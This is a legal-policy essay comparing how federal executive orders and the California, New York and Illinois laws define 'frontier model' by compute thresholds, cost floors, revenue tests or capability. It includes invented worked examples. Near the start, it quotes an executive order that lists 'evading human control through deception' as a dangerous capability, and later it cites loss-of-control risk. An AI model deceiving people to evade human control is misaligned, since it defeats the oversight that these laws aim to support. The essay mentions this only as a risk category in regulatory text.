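*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful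 cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using these abilities.

This is mainly a critical-capability definition, although the conditions about data and parameters concern how developers build the model. The definition would have been hard to use for the reporting duty, which extended to companies that only intended to develop such a model. The order therefore directed the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for which models companies had to report, and supplied temporary ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

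The reporting duty had a security purpose, but it applied on the basis of compute, with a count of operations as the evidence. The capability definition explained why the government wanted the reports, but until Commerce acted, it did not determine who had to file them.

The biological threshold even covered models that the capability definition left out. Take an invented model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence:

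C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so its developer would have had to report it. But it does not meet the main definition, because it has too few parameters, was not trained on broad data, and is useful in few contexts. The lower threshold was therefore a separate rule for a separate danger, rather than just a quick way to find models that met the main definition. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people could use biological design tools to create new pathogens, or to alter a genetic sequence just enough to evade screening.

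Since the lower number makes sense only as a precaution against harm, the same purpose is more likely for the 10^26 figure beside it.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then, California's legislature had borrowed the order's higher compute threshold.

### The two versions of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models". Both of its main versions defined these models using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a second test. The May 2024 version covered any model that met either test, so a model below the threshold could still qualify. The final version required both, so reaching the threshold was no longer enough.

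The May version's second test compared a model's expected performance on common general benchmarks with that of a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, and it had no criterion for danger. A model could therefore qualify by compute, shown by a FLOP count, or by expected general capability, shown by a forecast. Because the second test was fixed at the 2024 level of performance, it was in effect a compute threshold that fell as methods improved, and it did not rise with the frontier.

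The final version's second test was the $100 million cost floor, calculated at average cloud prices when training began. Both tests concerned how the developer built the model.

The table applies the two versions to four invented models trained in 2027. It assumes that the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year from 2024, that a 10^26 FLOP run cost $100 million in 2024, and that the price of compute halves every 2.1 years.

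| Training compute | Cost in 2027 | May 2024 version | Final version, if the threshold stayed at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $112 million | Covered | Covered |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $56 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $0.7 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The May version covers the $2 million model because, after three years of better methods, about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. This kept capable models in scope, but it would also have covered companies with quite modest budgets, so the complaint that the bill would stifle innovation had some merit against that version. The much narrower final version would have exempted the $56 million model, which is above the compute threshold, only because computing had become cheaper.

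*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that the cost floor made no difference at first, because any run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million in 2024. Heim and Koessler give a lower estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. If their estimate is right, the floor raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP from the start.

The final bill would also have let California's Government Operations Agency choose a new compute threshold from 2027, but not a new cost floor. The agency could therefore have narrowed the bill's coverage by raising the threshold, but could have done little to widen it by lowering the threshold. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP to keep up with better methods, the bill would have covered almost no additional models, because a training run of that size cost about $10 million at 2024 prices, which was below the cost floor.

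Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom treated compute and cost as proxies for danger and objected that they missed too much. That is a fair criticism of the final version, because its cost floor would have made it miss more each year. The May version would have met only part of his objection. It could have covered a small general model, but not a specialised biology model, which would do badly on general benchmarks. The executive order's threshold of 10^23 FLOP dealt better with specialised biology models.

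### SB 53

California enacted a successor, SB 53, in September 2025, again using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, begins with the legislature's findings. The legislature was concerned that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It wanted to learn about serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

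The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which is close to Newsom's objection to SB 1047. It left this problem for later, finding that California may need more legislation if those risks emerge.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10 ..." operations. The evidence is again a count of operations. A developer cannot remove its model from the category by showing that the model is weak, and no official can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 therefore uses a development-path definition, even though the legislature adopted it out of concern about capabilities.

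The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A rule that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would not cover it. Compute used to run the model after training does not count. The text contains nothing about compute used to generate artificial training data, which the EU usually includes.

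The rule is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose company A publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and company B trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but SB 53 puts its duties on "frontier developers", which it defines as persons who *have used*, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Read literally, this definition covers neither company. It also seems to leave out someone who fine-tunes an openly published frontier model on virology papers, since that takes very little compute.

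The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. An earlier draft had no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model when they release it, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

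The law addresses capability through that framework, in which a large developer has to describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds to the results. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Compute thus determines which models the law covers, and each company decides for itself which capabilities are too dangerous.

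### The annual review in California

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. The review is meant to keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

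Those three considerations favour compute, for the practical reasons that led people to choose it. The stated aim, however, is relative to the frontier. If the largest training runs reached 10^28 FLOP, a model just above 10^26 would no longer be at the frontier, and the department would have good reason to recommend a higher threshold. Some of the models no longer covered after that change might still be able to help a novice make a weapon. Under SB 53's findings, those models would be a matter for additional legislation.

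The department can only make recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature amends the law. In a bill analysis published by the California Legislature, the bill's author says the bill would authorise the Attorney General to adjust its scope, but the enacted text contains no such power. SB 53 is therefore more rigid than the final SB 1047, which would have let an agency change the compute threshold.

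### SB 53 applied to two models

The first of the four invented models used earlier took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and turned out weak. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains it. The company becomes a large frontier developer as soon as training begins. Its published framework must explain how it protects the unreleased parameters from theft, so the law covers the training period, before anyone can test the model.

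In September, good tests find nothing dangerous in the model, but it remains a frontier model. The company must publish a summary of the tests when it releases the model, report any critical safety incident, and include the model in its regular summaries of risks from internal use. But the framework ties safeguards to test results, so the company can apply light ones. Covering a harmless model by mistake therefore adds little work for the company beyond the testing and some paperwork.

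If the same company had only $50 million in revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish the basic facts about its model but not a risk assessment, even if the model had turned out extremely dangerous.

The second model was distilled from a stronger one, took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and can help a novice make a biological weapon. SB 53 doesn't count the compute behind the stronger model, so the distilled model is at a twentieth of the threshold and is not a frontier model. A large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to test this one. Under the law, reporting incidents that involve models below the threshold is "encouraged, but not required." The European Commission could try to designate such a model, but no California official has that power.

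Light duties put little burden on the developers of harmless models, which is usually an argument for a low threshold. A threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP is therefore a strange choice for finding dangerous models. It makes more sense as a way to learn about the leading companies' models without regulating anyone else, which is one of the aims stated in the law's findings.

### New York and Illinois

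New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In a New York State Senate print of the Act as first passed, a model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An earlier print set no minimum cost for distilled models.

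The $5 million floor might have excluded the distilled model that can help make a weapon. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the model's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost exactly $5 million, which is not above the floor. At Heim and Koessler's price, it would cost $3.5 million. As computing became cheaper, larger distilled models would have been excluded too.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's SB 53, so the two definitions share the same purpose, criterion and evidence. The amendment narrowed the law by removing distilled models, but widened it to cover foundation models above 10^26 FLOP even if they cost less than $100 million, which will matter more as prices fall.

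The amended Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The Act does not expressly let the office redefine "frontier model". A regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, so the office probably couldn't change the 10^26 figure on its own. From 2028, the office will publish yearly reports that may recommend updates to the Act.

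Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue are "materially identical" to those in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law's purpose again concerns catastrophic risk, but its criterion and the evidence for meeting it concern compute.

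The bill's wording may differ on shared training. An earlier print of the Illinois bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. It doesn't require the developer to have supplied all the compute. Under this wording, Company B in the earlier example, which pushed another company's model past 10^26 FLOP, would have a weaker argument that the law did not apply.

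That print also required large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would check whether the company complied with the law and followed its own framework. The audits could make the companies' capability tests more trustworthy, but an auditor who found a model harmless could not remove it from the category.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110. The order set 10^26 as a temporary figure, which Commerce was supposed to replace and then update regularly. Three states have written it into statutes that only their legislatures can change. None of them kept the order's capability definition or its lower threshold for biological data. Their definitions cover only models trained on broad data, so a model trained purely on genetic sequences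 falls outside them regardless of its size.

### Regulating developers instead of models

The three state laws use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A legislature could go further, drop the test for models, and apply the rules to any AI company above a certain size.

A rule that applies to the whole company has some advantages. Security against theft, internal oversight and whistleblower protection depend largely on how a company operates, so it would be odd to require them based on whether one training run used slightly less or slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. A company usually knows its budget or last year's revenue before it starts training. The rule could also cover the company's smaller models, including distilled ones. But it would miss a dangerous model from a small company, and it would need to define AI development to avoid covering every large business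 that trains a model to forecast sales.

An earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, with at least one of those models costing more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced the Act's compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue.

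Suppose a startup raises $3 billion from investors and spends $400 million of it training a very capable model, but has not yet sold anything. It is a large developer under the spending test but not under the revenue test, which lets it avoid the duty to publish a framework or risk assessments until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, unless it has a wealthy affiliate. Revenue is a poor measure of who is building powerful models, though it reasonably indicates who can afford to comply.

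Spending on training is a fact about how a company develops AI, so a spending test is a development-path definition applied to companies. Spending is related to capability for much the same reasons as compute, and a fixed sum buys more compute as computing gets cheaper. Revenue fits neither kind of definition, because it doesn't describe how a developer builds a model or what the model can do. SB 53 and its successors use revenue to divide the companies that meet the compute threshold.

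### Certainty and the limits on agencies

A legislature that imposes penalties needs a test that companies can apply. New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company can use its own records to work out whether it has exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It would find it much harder to determine whether a model shows "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", as the executive order's main definition required. The states also use the same threshold, so a company rarely has to check its compute three times.

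Congress has a further reason to prefer a number. Federal agencies often fill in the details of terms that Congress leaves vague. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's view counts only so far as it persuades them.

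*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law covered "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would probably choose whichever reading it thought better.

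The same could happen with AI. Suppose Congress told an agency to set safety standards for "frontier models" but did not tell it to define the term. If the agency chose 10^25 FLOP, a developer could argue in court that the true frontier began at 10^26, and the agency could no longer win just by showing that its definition was reasonable. The agency might also choose a cautious definition to avoid such lawsuits. If Congress wrote 10^26 into the statute, developers could dispute only how to count the FLOP.

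Under *Loper Bright*, agencies can still define terms when Congress clearly tells them to. A statute modelled on Executive Order 14110, which explicitly directed Commerce to set the technical conditions, would probably be safe under that rule. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal that a federal agency write a "dynamic" definition could work if Congress explicitly authorized the agency to do so.

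Congress would still have to decide how much authority to give the agency. If the agency could change only the FLOP threshold, it might be unable to respond when reinforcement learning or heavy computation during use made that threshold less informative. A broader grant would give unelected officials more control over which companies to regulate and would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Congress can currently delegate authority if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is an easy standard to meet. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the relevant policy decisions and leave only details to agencies. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, an instruction simply to "define frontier model" might not be enough.

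These limits do not explain the state laws, because *Loper Bright* concerns how federal courts review federal agencies. California, New York and Illinois have their own rules about what their agencies may do. California's legislature was willing to let an agency set the compute threshold in SB 1047. Keeping that power for itself in SB 53 was a political choice, as was New York's adoption of nearly the same text.

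### The federal return to capability

The federal government has meanwhile gone back to defining frontier AI by what it can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, models will qualify based on their cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified benchmarking process. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to set the precise definition.

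The purpose here is to protect government and private networks, and the criterion is cyber capability, judged by a model's benchmark results. Training compute need not be considered. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical for cybersecurity three months later, would be an obvious candidate regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used.

A capability definition is easier to use in this order than in the state laws because the review happens after training, when there is a model to test. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that cannot see the classified benchmarks may not know whether its model qualifies, but it won't be fined for a wrong judgment. Secret criteria would be much harder to defend if Congress made the review compulsory.

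The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions two congressional proposals that go beyond voluntary review. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would provide for security testing of frontier models. Each would need a criterion for which models it covers. Because both involve testing, Congress could use compute to select the models to test and capability to decide what happens afterwards.
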